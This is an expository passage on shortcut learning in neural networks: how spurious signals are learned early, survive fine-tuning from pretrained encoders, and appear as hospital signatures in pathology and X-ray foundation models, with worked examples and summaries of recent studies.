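Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe the same effect for networks with many layers. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one example changes the output on another. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into separate patterns, and the error on pattern i shrinks over training time t as

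e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns shared by many training examples tend to have large eigenvalues. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the task signal's, then by the time the network has learned 99% of the shortcut, it has learned only 37% of the task signal. The formula is exact only for extremely wide networks trained on squared error. But the researchers also checked a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. In both, labels based on the shortcut lined up with the fast-learning patterns better than the correct labels did.

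The spurious signal does not have to be much stronger for this to happen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that it learns the spurious signal faster at the start if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious signal and the task signal, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious signal agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so an advantage of about 11% in strength is enough.

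### Why training can stop before the harder signal

A head start matters because it can keep the network from learning the task signal just as well. The gradient contains the model's error as a factor. Once the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and the example has almost no further effect on the weights. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) is named after this effect. In one experiment, a small network learned to separate two groups of points using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a narrow gap allowed the horizontal coordinate alone to separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this.

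In the 4,000 X-rays, the border gives the wrong answer for 200 images, and these keep producing large gradients. The network could learn from them to look at the lungs, but with millions of weights it can also memorise them by their incidental details. Puli and colleagues observed this in their linear model, which fitted the exceptions using the noise. Its training error was close to zero whether or not the shortcut gave the correct answer, but on new examples it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut was correct and about 30% of the time when it was not.

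Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that linear models were almost unaffected by availability. The two results are compatible because the datasets differ. In Hermann's data the classes overlap, so there is one best set of weights, and making an input ten times larger makes its best weight ten times smaller. In Puli's data many sets of weights separate the classes perfectly. Gradient descent then tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, which relies more on inputs with large values. Fixed-feature transfer on a small dataset resembles Puli's case, because with a 1,024-number embedding and fewer than 1,000 images, a last layer can nearly always separate the classes perfectly.

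The tendency to learn simple, prominent signals first is called simplicity bias, and its strength depends on design choices. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object. Changing only the activation function, the non-linear step between layers, shifted the network's reliance from one half of the image to the other, though the simple signals dominated again after enough training. Learning different signals at more even rates does not always help either. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard gradient descent with Muon, a training procedure that makes a network learn more evenly in this way. On digits with a spurious pixel added, Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but standard gradient descent did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the more prominent signal.

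### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from a simple signal to a complex one. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Each candidate rule has a total cost of

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of bits per example wasted because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while the task rule takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.05. With 1,000 examples the shortcut costs 500 bits and the task rule 2,050. With 10,000 examples they cost 3,200 and 2,500. The switch comes at 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200 examples.

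The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help. When the most predictive signal was a large set of watermarks, networks relied on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples to learn them. Networks also switch to the task rule only if it predicts better than the shortcut. In the 4,000 X-rays, the border predicts better, so collecting more images from the same two hospitals in the same way would not help.

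Marty and colleagues suggest that complex rules take fewer bits to describe after pretraining, because the pretrained model already contains part of their description. If the task rule in the example took only 700 bits, the switch would come at 2,000 examples instead of 7,200. They did not test this suggestion, since all their networks started from random weights. Pretraining could just as well reduce the bits needed to describe a spurious signal, if the encoder already represents it.

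### Weights that fine-tuning never changes

A model can also inherit a spurious signal from pretraining, and Salman and colleagues use a linear model to explain how it survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights. Each update is the error times a training input x, so the total change in the weights is a sum of multiples of training inputs, however long training lasts. If a direction v is at right angles to every training input, so that v·x = 0 for all of them, no update has any component along v, and the model's sensitivity in that direction stays unchanged. At least one such direction must exist if there are fewer training examples than numbers in each input.

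A model with two inputs is enough to show this. The first input is +1 for clouded lungs and −1 for clear ones, and the second is 1 for a dark border and 0 otherwise. The source model was trained on data in which dark borders indicated illness, and its weights are (0, 4). The developers fine-tune it with a learning rate of 1 on X-rays from a hospital whose scanner never produces a dark border.

1. The first patient is ill, with inputs (1, 0). The score is 0 and the probability 0.5, so the error is −0.5. Subtracting −0.5 × (1, 0) gives weights of (0.5, 4).
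2. The second patient is healthy, with inputs (−1, 0). The score is −0.5 and the probability 0.38. Subtracting 0.38 × (−1, 0) gives (0.88, 4).
3. The developers continue until the weights are (3, 4). The border's weight has not moved, because its input was always 0.

The model now classifies every X-ray from this hospital correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 95%. A healthy patient at another hospital whose X-ray has a dark border gets a score of −3 + 4 = 1, or a 73% probability of pneumonia. Without the border, the probability would be 5%.

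One contrary example during fine-tuning would have reduced the border's weight substantially. If the first patient had been healthy with a dark border, the inputs would have been (−1, 1), the score 4 and the probability 0.98, and a single update would have cut the weight from 4 to 3.02.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved the other half of the argument. They considered logistic regression on data that no rule can separate perfectly, trained until the weights stop changing. The final weights are

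ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to all the data)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. In every direction that the data cover, the starting weights end up making no difference at all. In the remaining directions they survive intact.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, is an exception because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the data involve it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step multiplies the border's weight by 0.999, so the weight halves after about 690 steps. The lungs' weight shrinks too, but training on the data keeps restoring it. Fine-tuning is often too short for weight decay to help much. Salman and colleagues' settings for one experiment on CelebA imply about 200 steps. In a linear model, with momentum and a learning rate that rises and falls steadily, that is enough to remove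 roughly 40% of a weight the data don't involve. Their settings for an experiment on cats and dogs would remove about 0.01%.

In real networks, unlike in this example, developers replace the last layer, so the old connection between the border and a class disappears. But the encoder still responds to the border, so the border still changes the embedding. If it changes numbers that the new last layer uses, it will affect the new answers too.

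### Inherited links in image networks

Salman and colleagues deliberately planted a spurious signal by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 on the result and fine-tuned it on several other datasets that contained no yellow squares. They then added the square to test images that the model had classified correctly and counted the new errors. On every dataset in the comparison, the square caused more errors after fixed-feature transfer than it did in models pretrained without squares. With full-network fine-tuning, the effect was smaller but still present. Other network designs mostly did not show the effect when all layers could change, so the full-network result for the square may be partly peculiar to ResNet-18. The share of dog pictures with the square in pretraining did not predict how much of the effect survived.

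They next used signals that occur naturally. From MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they built a pretraining set in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned on 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people in any picture. A person in the picture still strongly affected the model's answers, whichever way they fine-tuned it.

For CelebA, the task was to tell old faces from young ones. In the pretraining set, 80% of the old faces belonged to men and 80% of the young ones to women. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 other faces, in which age and gender were unrelated. This fine-tuning set was all women in one version, 80% women in another, and half women in a third. In every version, and with both kinds of fine-tuning, the model was more sensitive to gender than a model pretrained on balanced data.

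Finally, the researchers looked for links that ordinary ImageNet training produces on its own. A network pretrained on ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a yellow circle, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a wire pattern. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, none of them balls or fences. Overlaying the circle or the wire pattern on the test images shifted the fine-tuned model's predictions heavily towards particular classes. It did not affect a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

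| Signal learned in pretraining | Signal in the fine-tuning data | Fixed-feature transfer | Full-network fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | Absent | Survives | Survives, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Spread evenly over the classes | Partly survives | Removed |
| People beside dogs | Absent | Survives | Survives |
| Gender linked to age | Women only | Survives | Survives |
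| Gender linked to age | Both genders, balanced by age | Survives | Survives |
| Fence and tennis-ball patterns | Absent | Survives | Survives |

The fence and tennis-ball patterns survived even though CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. As in the linear model, a large dataset does not protect against a signal that never appears in it.

### When fine-tuning data overwrite an inherited link

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained one network to recognise gender in CelebA faces, which ensured that its embedding represented gender prominently. As controls, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images per attribute. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate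 between women and men.

Starting from the gender network produced more bias than starting from a control for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), and no more bias for the other seven. This test is somewhat lenient because it used the most biased of the three controls. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder for a network to detect than gender. The second condition fits the account of simplicity bias, because a network is more likely to use an easy signal already in the embedding when the task signal is hard to detect.

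More fine-tuning data removed the difference in bias between the gender network and the control. The two reached the same level at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely tied to gender in the data. Models trained from scratch on small datasets were less biased but much less accurate.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of the fine-tuning data. They set up a task in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and used MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images with the same mix, the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. The researchers raised the women's share in the fine-tuning data but kept the test set the same:

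| Women among people with eye bags, in fine-tuning | AUC | Gap in false positives, new images | Gap in false positives, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 17 points |

The third column gives the gap when the researchers chose different images to reach the new mix. The last column gives the gap when they kept the original images but gave some more weight than others. Reweighting needs no new photographs, but it worked less well. In both cases, AUC fell by only about 0.03 at the 40% mix. With just 128 images, the mix had to change more to have a similar effect.

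These gaps, including the original 46 points, combine bias from the pretrained network with bias from the fine-tuning data, in which most people with eye bags were men. Changing the mix reduces both, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The result supports curating the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show that a ten-point change in the mix removes nearly half of the bias a model inherits from pretraining.

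### Frozen layers or missing variation

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network. This explains one result well. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly across the classes in the fine-tuning data, full-network fine-tuning removed the model's reliance on the square, but fixed-feature transfer did not. The square probably affected many of the embedding values that the last layer needed for the task, so retraining that layer could not remove the reliance without reducing accuracy.

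But freezing alone can't explain why spurious correlations persist. Those involving people beside dogs, gender and age, and the two ImageNet patterns all persisted even when every layer could change. Freezing doesn't always prevent correction either, since other researchers have overcome spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer on suitable data.

Whether the signal varied in the fine-tuning data better explains most of the disagreement, as the linear argument predicts. All of Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning data included both men and women, so the images could contradict a rule based on gender. In the experiments with people and with the ImageNet patterns, no fine-tuning image contained the signal, so none could contradict the inherited rule.

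The balanced CelebA faces are the exception. They included equal numbers of men and women at each age, and all layers could change, yet a model that started out biased remained more sensitive to gender. The set had 10,000 images, well above the 4,096 at which Wang and Russakovsky saw the difference disappear. Training may have been too short. The proof by Cohen-Wang and colleagues applies only once the weights have stopped changing, which may take more than the roughly 200 updates used here. Another possible reason is that pretraining and fine-tuning used the same task, so the inherited rule was already fairly accurate and produced only moderate errors to correct. Wang and Russakovsky, by contrast, pretrained on gender, fine-tuned on something else, and chose the learning rate and weight decay that worked best on validation data. Nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time,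 so it remains unclear how long full-network fine-tuning on balanced data must last to remove an inherited link.

### What pretraining can and cannot cure

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether a better pretrained model also protects developers from spurious signals in their own data. They distinguished two reasons a model can fail on new data. The inputs may be unlike any in its training data, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs, or they may be of a familiar kind but with a spurious link that no longer holds.

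Researchers measured how much better a pretrained model does on new data than its accuracy on the original data would predict, given the trend among models trained from scratch. They created four versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned two pretrained networks on each. Pretraining helped substantially when the new images were upside down or had a colour tint absent from training. It gave almost no benefit when the training images had a tint correlated with the class and the new images did not, or when only the class frequencies changed. Scale did not seem to solve the problem on natural data either. Of 55 pretrained models, the largest of which had learned from two billion captioned images, none beat the trend by more than 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original.

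The same theorem explains this pattern. The tint varies in the fine-tuning data and predicts the label there, so the model learns to use it whatever its starting weights. The dark border in the 4,000 X-rays also varies and predicts the label, so a better pretrained model would probably not stop the network from using it. Pretraining may help somewhat when the data contain a few counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an argument from research on language models that pretrained models can generalise better from such examples than models trained from scratch. If so, the 200 X-rays in which the border is misleading might help a pretrained network more than one with random starting weights.

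If pretraining already enables a model to handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data can be narrow as long as they are free of the spurious link. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of women but 2% of men are blond. They edited 32 photographs of women to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour and almost nothing else changed. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, on the resulting 64 images. The model was more robust than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA, as measured by accuracy on the group each handled worst. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

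This success depended on the pretrained model as well as on the editing. The 64 images contained no men, so what CLIP had already learned about men's faces carried over and turned out to be useful. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned on women only, but their pretrained model had learned to associate men with age, and that association carried over. Leaving a group out of the fine-tuning data is therefore risky, because the results for that group depend on what the pretrained model has learned about it.

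### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models also appear to conflict on this question. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) found that altering a pretrained model before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias in the resulting text classifier, while slight changes to how often words or groups occurred together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's results for images.

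*From Global to Local* (2025) also concludes that pretraining bias matters little, in this case for versions of CLIP. Its researchers could not easily predict how the models would rank by bias after adaptation from how they ranked before it. They argue that different pretrained models converge on the same representation when adapted to the same language model. However, the lack of correlation between the rankings is weak evidence that each model lost its own bias. If all the models inherited about the same amount of bias, chance alone could change their order.

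Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached the opposite conclusion with a direct experiment. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a model favours a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". They used LoRA to fine-tune two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with sample answers, three times per pairing with different random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same collection, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instructions.

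The effect was consistent but not large. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers had fine-tuned without LoRA, so the result does not seem to depend on LoRA's restricted updates.

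Adapting a model through its prompt alone changes no weights, so inherited biases should persist, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) confirms that they do. In a task where models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, gender bias before prompting correlated with gender bias after prompting at 0.94 or higher. Each of several prompts designed to reduce bias helped in some cases, but none helped consistently.

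Whether fine-tuning or pretraining is the main source of bias may again depend on what varies in the fine-tuning data. Baksi and colleagues changed the co-occurrences that their classifiers could use. Itzhak and colleagues used general instruction collections, which probably contain few pairs of questions that differ only in framing and have the same correct answer. Without such pairs, training is unlikely to change how the model responds to framing. None of these studies tested whether adding them would remove the inherited bias, as the bias from the yellow square disappeared when Salman and colleagues spread the square evenly over the classes.

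## Hospital signatures in pretrained medical image models

The pretrained networks in Salman and colleagues' experiments learned their spurious signals from labelled images. Many medical image encoders are pretrained without labels, so there is no label for a spurious signal to predict. They still encode which hospital an image came from, and researchers have measured this most thoroughly in pathology.

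A laboratory prepares tissue for diagnosis by fixing it, slicing it thinly, staining it, usually with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, and scanning the slide. Laboratories do each step a little differently, which leaves a site signature in the image. In Camelyon, a public collection of lymph node slides, images from one of two hospitals are noticeably more purple than images from the other. A scanned slide is too large for most networks to process whole, so software cuts it into small square patches, and the encoder produces an embedding for each patch. Developers pretrain these encoders on up to two billion patches. The encoders are called foundation models because many later classifiers start from the same one.

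### Why training without labels stores the hospital

SimCLR, a widely used method of training without labels, makes two altered copies of every image by randomly cropping it, shifting its colours and blurring it. It then trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to copies of the same image and dissimilar embeddings to copies of different images. The encoder can lower its training error by encoding any property that survives the alterations and differs between images, whether or not that property is related to disease.

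Suppose a batch contains 128 patches, 16 from each of eight hospitals. Picking out a copy's partner from 128 candidates takes 7 bits of information (2⁷ = 128). Recognising the hospital narrows the candidates to 16, which supplies 3 of the 7 bits. An encoder that records the stain and the scanner therefore has nearly half the information it needs, even if it represents nothing about the cells. Random colour shifts make the stain a less reliable clue, but only to the extent that they resemble the real differences between laboratories.

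*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compares 20 pathology encoders, ten of which were trained with DINOv2 or a variant of it. DINOv2 trains one network to reproduce another's output for a different crop of the same picture, with safeguards against giving every picture the same output. Two crops of one patch share their stain and scanner, so recording the hospital also helps the network match the other's output.

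In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) doubt that a later classifier can cleanly ignore the hospital differences an encoder records, even if the encoder ought to record them because the images really do differ. Hospitals treat different patients, so properties such as cancer risk are probably correlated with the hospital. The parts of the embedding that represent the hospital would then also represent some biology, and developers could not discard one without losing some of the other.

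In pathology, developers often use fixed-feature transfer. Suppose three teams use the same frozen encoder, one to grade prostate cancer, one to find metastases and one to predict a mutation. Their labels and slides differ, but all three classifiers receive embeddings that strongly encode the hospital. Each classifier is likely to use that signal if the hospital predicts the label in its team's data, as Mount Sinai did for pneumonia. Correcting one classifier doesn't correct the other two, because the encoder still passes the hospital signal to them.

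### The robustness index

A probe can show that an embedding contains the hospital, but not whether the hospital matters more than the disease. For this, de Jong and colleagues proposed the robustness index. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. Their index is a ratio of two counts over the whole dataset:

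R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that biology dominates, and a value below 1 means that the centre does.

PathoROB, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, uses a different formula under the same name. It counts only the neighbours that match the patch in exactly one respect. With SO for neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and OS for neighbours of another class from the same hospital,

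RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This index runs from 0, where the hospital dominates completely, to 1, where biology does. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Number | Same class | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | Yes | No |
| Normal, hospital A | 3 | No | Yes |
| Normal, hospital B | 1 | No | No |

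Six neighbours share the patch's class and eight share its hospital, so the ratio is 6/8 = 0.75. The PathoROB index is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The hospital dominates by both measures, since class and hospital are balanced at a ratio of 1, which corresponds to an index of 0.5. When computed on the same neighbours, the two measures always give the same answer about which dominates, because neighbours that match the patch in both class and hospital add equally to the top and bottom of the ratio.

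The same neighbours also bring the ratio closer to 1. If 40 of 50 neighbours match in both class and hospital, eight only in class and two only in hospital, the ratio is 48/42, or 1.14, while the PathoROB index is 0.8. The ratio can therefore be barely above 1 even when biology has a clear advantage. Values also depend on the number of neighbours, and *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the ratio with 25 instead of 50, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

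Of the ten foundation models that de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. The comparison somewhat favours the centre, because every patch carries the stain but some contain too little tissue structure to show where in the body they came from.

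The researchers then traced individual errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours, so they could identify the neighbours responsible for every mistake. They examined breast and colon cancer, which had slides from all five centres. If the centre played no part, one in five of the misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from there.

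Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, logistic regression can learn to give little weight to parts of the embedding that mostly reflect the centre. But logistic regression was also wrong more often on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often misclassified because of the centre. This suggests that the centre affects both classifiers, although a patch with few signs of its tissue type would be hard for either.

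### PathoROB and the effect on diagnoses

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 patches in four datasets, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and applied it to 20 foundation models. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026. The datasets are balanced, so if an encoder groups patches by hospital, the cause is the encoder and not an uneven mix of diseases in the test.

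The hospital could be recovered from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work. None of the 20 models was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites robustness scores of 0.463 to 0.877 from the preprint. In the researchers' two-dimensional maps of the Camelyon embeddings, Phikon-v2's map split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal tissue, then by hospital.

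Kömen and colleagues found that weakly robust embeddings could cause serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on them. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. One patch is not enough to estimate how common such errors are, but researchers can provoke them by leaving one class of a hospital's patches out of the training data. Correcting the images or embeddings afterwards made the errors considerably less likely but did not eliminate them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead retrains the encoders to reduce such errors.

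### Robustness patch by patch

A single score for an encoder can hide the patches on which the encoder fails. Grisi and colleagues also found that the PathoROB index leaves out much of the data. On Camelyon, the index uses each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, which are usually uninformative because they match the patch in both class and hospital. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149 out of 20,400 patches. Between 54% and 90% of patches therefore contribute nothing to the index, and the excluded patches vary by encoder.

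Their alternative gives every patch a score of its own. Let a be the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from another hospital, and b the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. The patch's margin is

(b − a) / (b + a)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Positive margins mean that biology dominates around that patch, and negative ones that the hospital does. The results on Camelyon for six of the 20 pathology encoders, and for a DINOv2 encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, were as follows:

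| Encoder | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
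| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, yet they are at opposite ends of the range. In Hibou-L, a typical patch is closer to tissue of the wrong class from the same hospital than to tissue of the right class from the other hospital, at about two-fifths of the distance. A developer comparing the two encoders' accuracy on familiar hospitals would have no reason to prefer CONCH. Across the 20 encoders, median margin was much more strongly correlated with accuracy at identifying the hospital (rank correlation −0.94) than with accuracy at recognising tumours (0.56).

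CONCH and Virchow2 had the same median, but CONCH had nearly twice as many patches where biology did not dominate. Every encoder had some such patches. The other two datasets, one covering four cancer types and the other oesophageal tissue, generally gave higher medians, but the worst tenth of patches still had a negative average margin for every encoder.

To test whether the margin predicts harm, the researchers used a test from PathoROB. They trained linear classifiers on a series of datasets in which the correlation between hospital and class increased from zero to perfect, then tested them on balanced data. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the correlation increased, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. For hospitals absent from training, the rank correlations were 0.64 to 0.85, probably because new hospitals cause other difficulties. PathoROB's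 simpler index predicted the losses at familiar hospitals about as well, so the margin is more useful for finding vulnerable patches than for ranking encoders. Both measures require hospital labels, so neither can reveal a signal that has not been labeled.

An encoder can carry a strong signature and still perform well. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides, each from a different patient but all from one hospital. Classifiers using the encoders' output identified the slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy was highest with HistoEncoder, which had been trained only on prostate tissue. HistoEncoder was also the best at grading cancer on a slide left out of training, with 60% accuracy compared with 47% to 52% for the others. An encoder that represents prostate tissue in detail may capture both the cancer's grade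 and features specific to each patient.

### Scale and variety of pretraining data

BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse pretraining data did best on PathoROB, along with models trained on images and text together. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of pretraining data. The two Virchow models are fairly comparable because both have 632 million weights. Virchow was trained on 1.5 million slides and Virchow2 on 3.1 million, and the ratio rose from 0.93 to 1.2 in the test by de Jong and colleagues. However, Virchow2's developers also changed the magnifications and the image alterations used in training, so the extra slides may not explain the whole increase.

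More pretraining data did not consistently help. Phikon-v2 was trained on almost ten times as many slides as Phikon and had a lower ratio. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and had the worst median margin on Camelyon, while CONCH, with about 21,000 slides and a seventh of Virchow2's weights, tied for the best. The encoder trained only on photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it recognised tumours less accurately than any of them. Pretraining on pathology slides can therefore make the hospital signature more prominent than it would be in a general-purpose encoder.

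Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that the robustness of pathology encoders improved with size up to around 300 to 600 million weights, then levelled off. They blurred, recoloured, rotated and otherwise altered patches, and measured how well classifiers on twelve encoders still performed. They found the same pattern when they tested on groups of patches unlike those in training. They conclude that the variety of the pretraining data and the design of the model matter more than size. This is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways at once, and they did not test hospital signatures directly.

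In some encoders, biology clearly dominates under controlled conditions. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 diagnoses, all either sarcomas (rare cancers of soft tissue and bone) or tumours that resemble them. For each diagnosis, they cut 30 slices from one tumour, had a different hospital laboratory stain each slice, and scanned the slides on three scanners. They plotted the embeddings from the two best-performing encoders, UNI-v2 and TITAN. Both encoders grouped the images by diagnosis, with no visible grouping by staining laboratory. Within each diagnosis, UNI-v2's embeddings formed smaller groups by scanner. TITAN, which produces one embedding for a whole slide, showed almost no such pattern.

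The design isolates staining well, because every laboratory received nearly identical tissue. But with only one tumour per diagnosis, the plots can't distinguish grouping by diagnosis from grouping by patient. The steps before staining, such as fixing the tissue, also did not vary within a diagnosis. The result doesn't carry over to every task, either. When Grisi and colleagues tested TITAN on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, labelled as benign or cancerous, its median margin was not positive. The fourteen kinds of tumour may differ from one another more than benign and cancerous prostate tissue do, which would make differences between hospitals less likely to dominate among the tumours.

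Good grouping did not guarantee equal accuracy elsewhere either. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on slides from one hospital and tested them on slides stained by 74 institutions. Average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses fell from 94% to 84% for UNI-v2 and from 93% to 87% for TITAN. For a ResNet-50 without pathology pretraining, it fell from 82% to 47%. Adding 121 slides from various institutions to the 835 training slides significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 but not TITAN. Developers who can't retrain an encoder can therefore still benefit from including varied slides in their own, much smaller dataset.

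### An X-ray encoder that matches images by their annotations

Site signatures can also be text on the image. CLIP learns by matching pictures with their captions, and words in a picture often help with this. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) froze PubMedCLIP and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

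They imitated the first months of the pandemic, when positive images were scarce. All 342 positive X-rays and 193 negative ones came from a public GitHub collection that gathers images from many sources. Another 2,597 negative X-rays came from the NIH. On a test set of 70 positive and 70 negative images, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 88.6%.

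The classifier correctly labeled all 45 negative NIH images but called 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images positive, a false positive rate of 40%. Combining the two sources had hidden this problem by lowering the overall rate to 14%. With only 25 images, the true rate for negative GitHub images could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, but even 23% would be a serious problem in a clinic. Balanced accuracy on the GitHub images alone was 75.2%.

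The researchers used a method called BiLRP to find which image features made the encoder's embeddings of two X-rays similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the corresponding values of the two embeddings and adding the products. BiLRP works backwards through the network from this sum and divides it among pairs of regions, one in each image. For pairs of positive X-rays, the largest contributions came from text-like annotations that appeared in both images, not from the lungs. A map of the embeddings also separated the two sources better than it separated sick from healthy patients.

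Attribution maps for the classifier showed the same reliance on text. Annotations in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH images, counted as evidence against COVID-19. Negative GitHub images had different annotations, so they lacked this evidence and the classifier often labeled them positive. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* traces this reliance to CLIP and calls such widely used encoders a "single point of failure".

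The training data, as well as the encoder, contributed to the false positives. Every positive training image came from GitHub, compared with 168 of the 2,720 negative ones. A rule that called every GitHub image positive would have an AUC of 0.97 on these data, by the same formula as for Mount Sinai and NIH, so any encoder that revealed the source would have let the classifier score well by relying on it. The researchers did not repeat the test with a different encoder, which would have shown how much PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text contributed.

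### Trucks, fish and people

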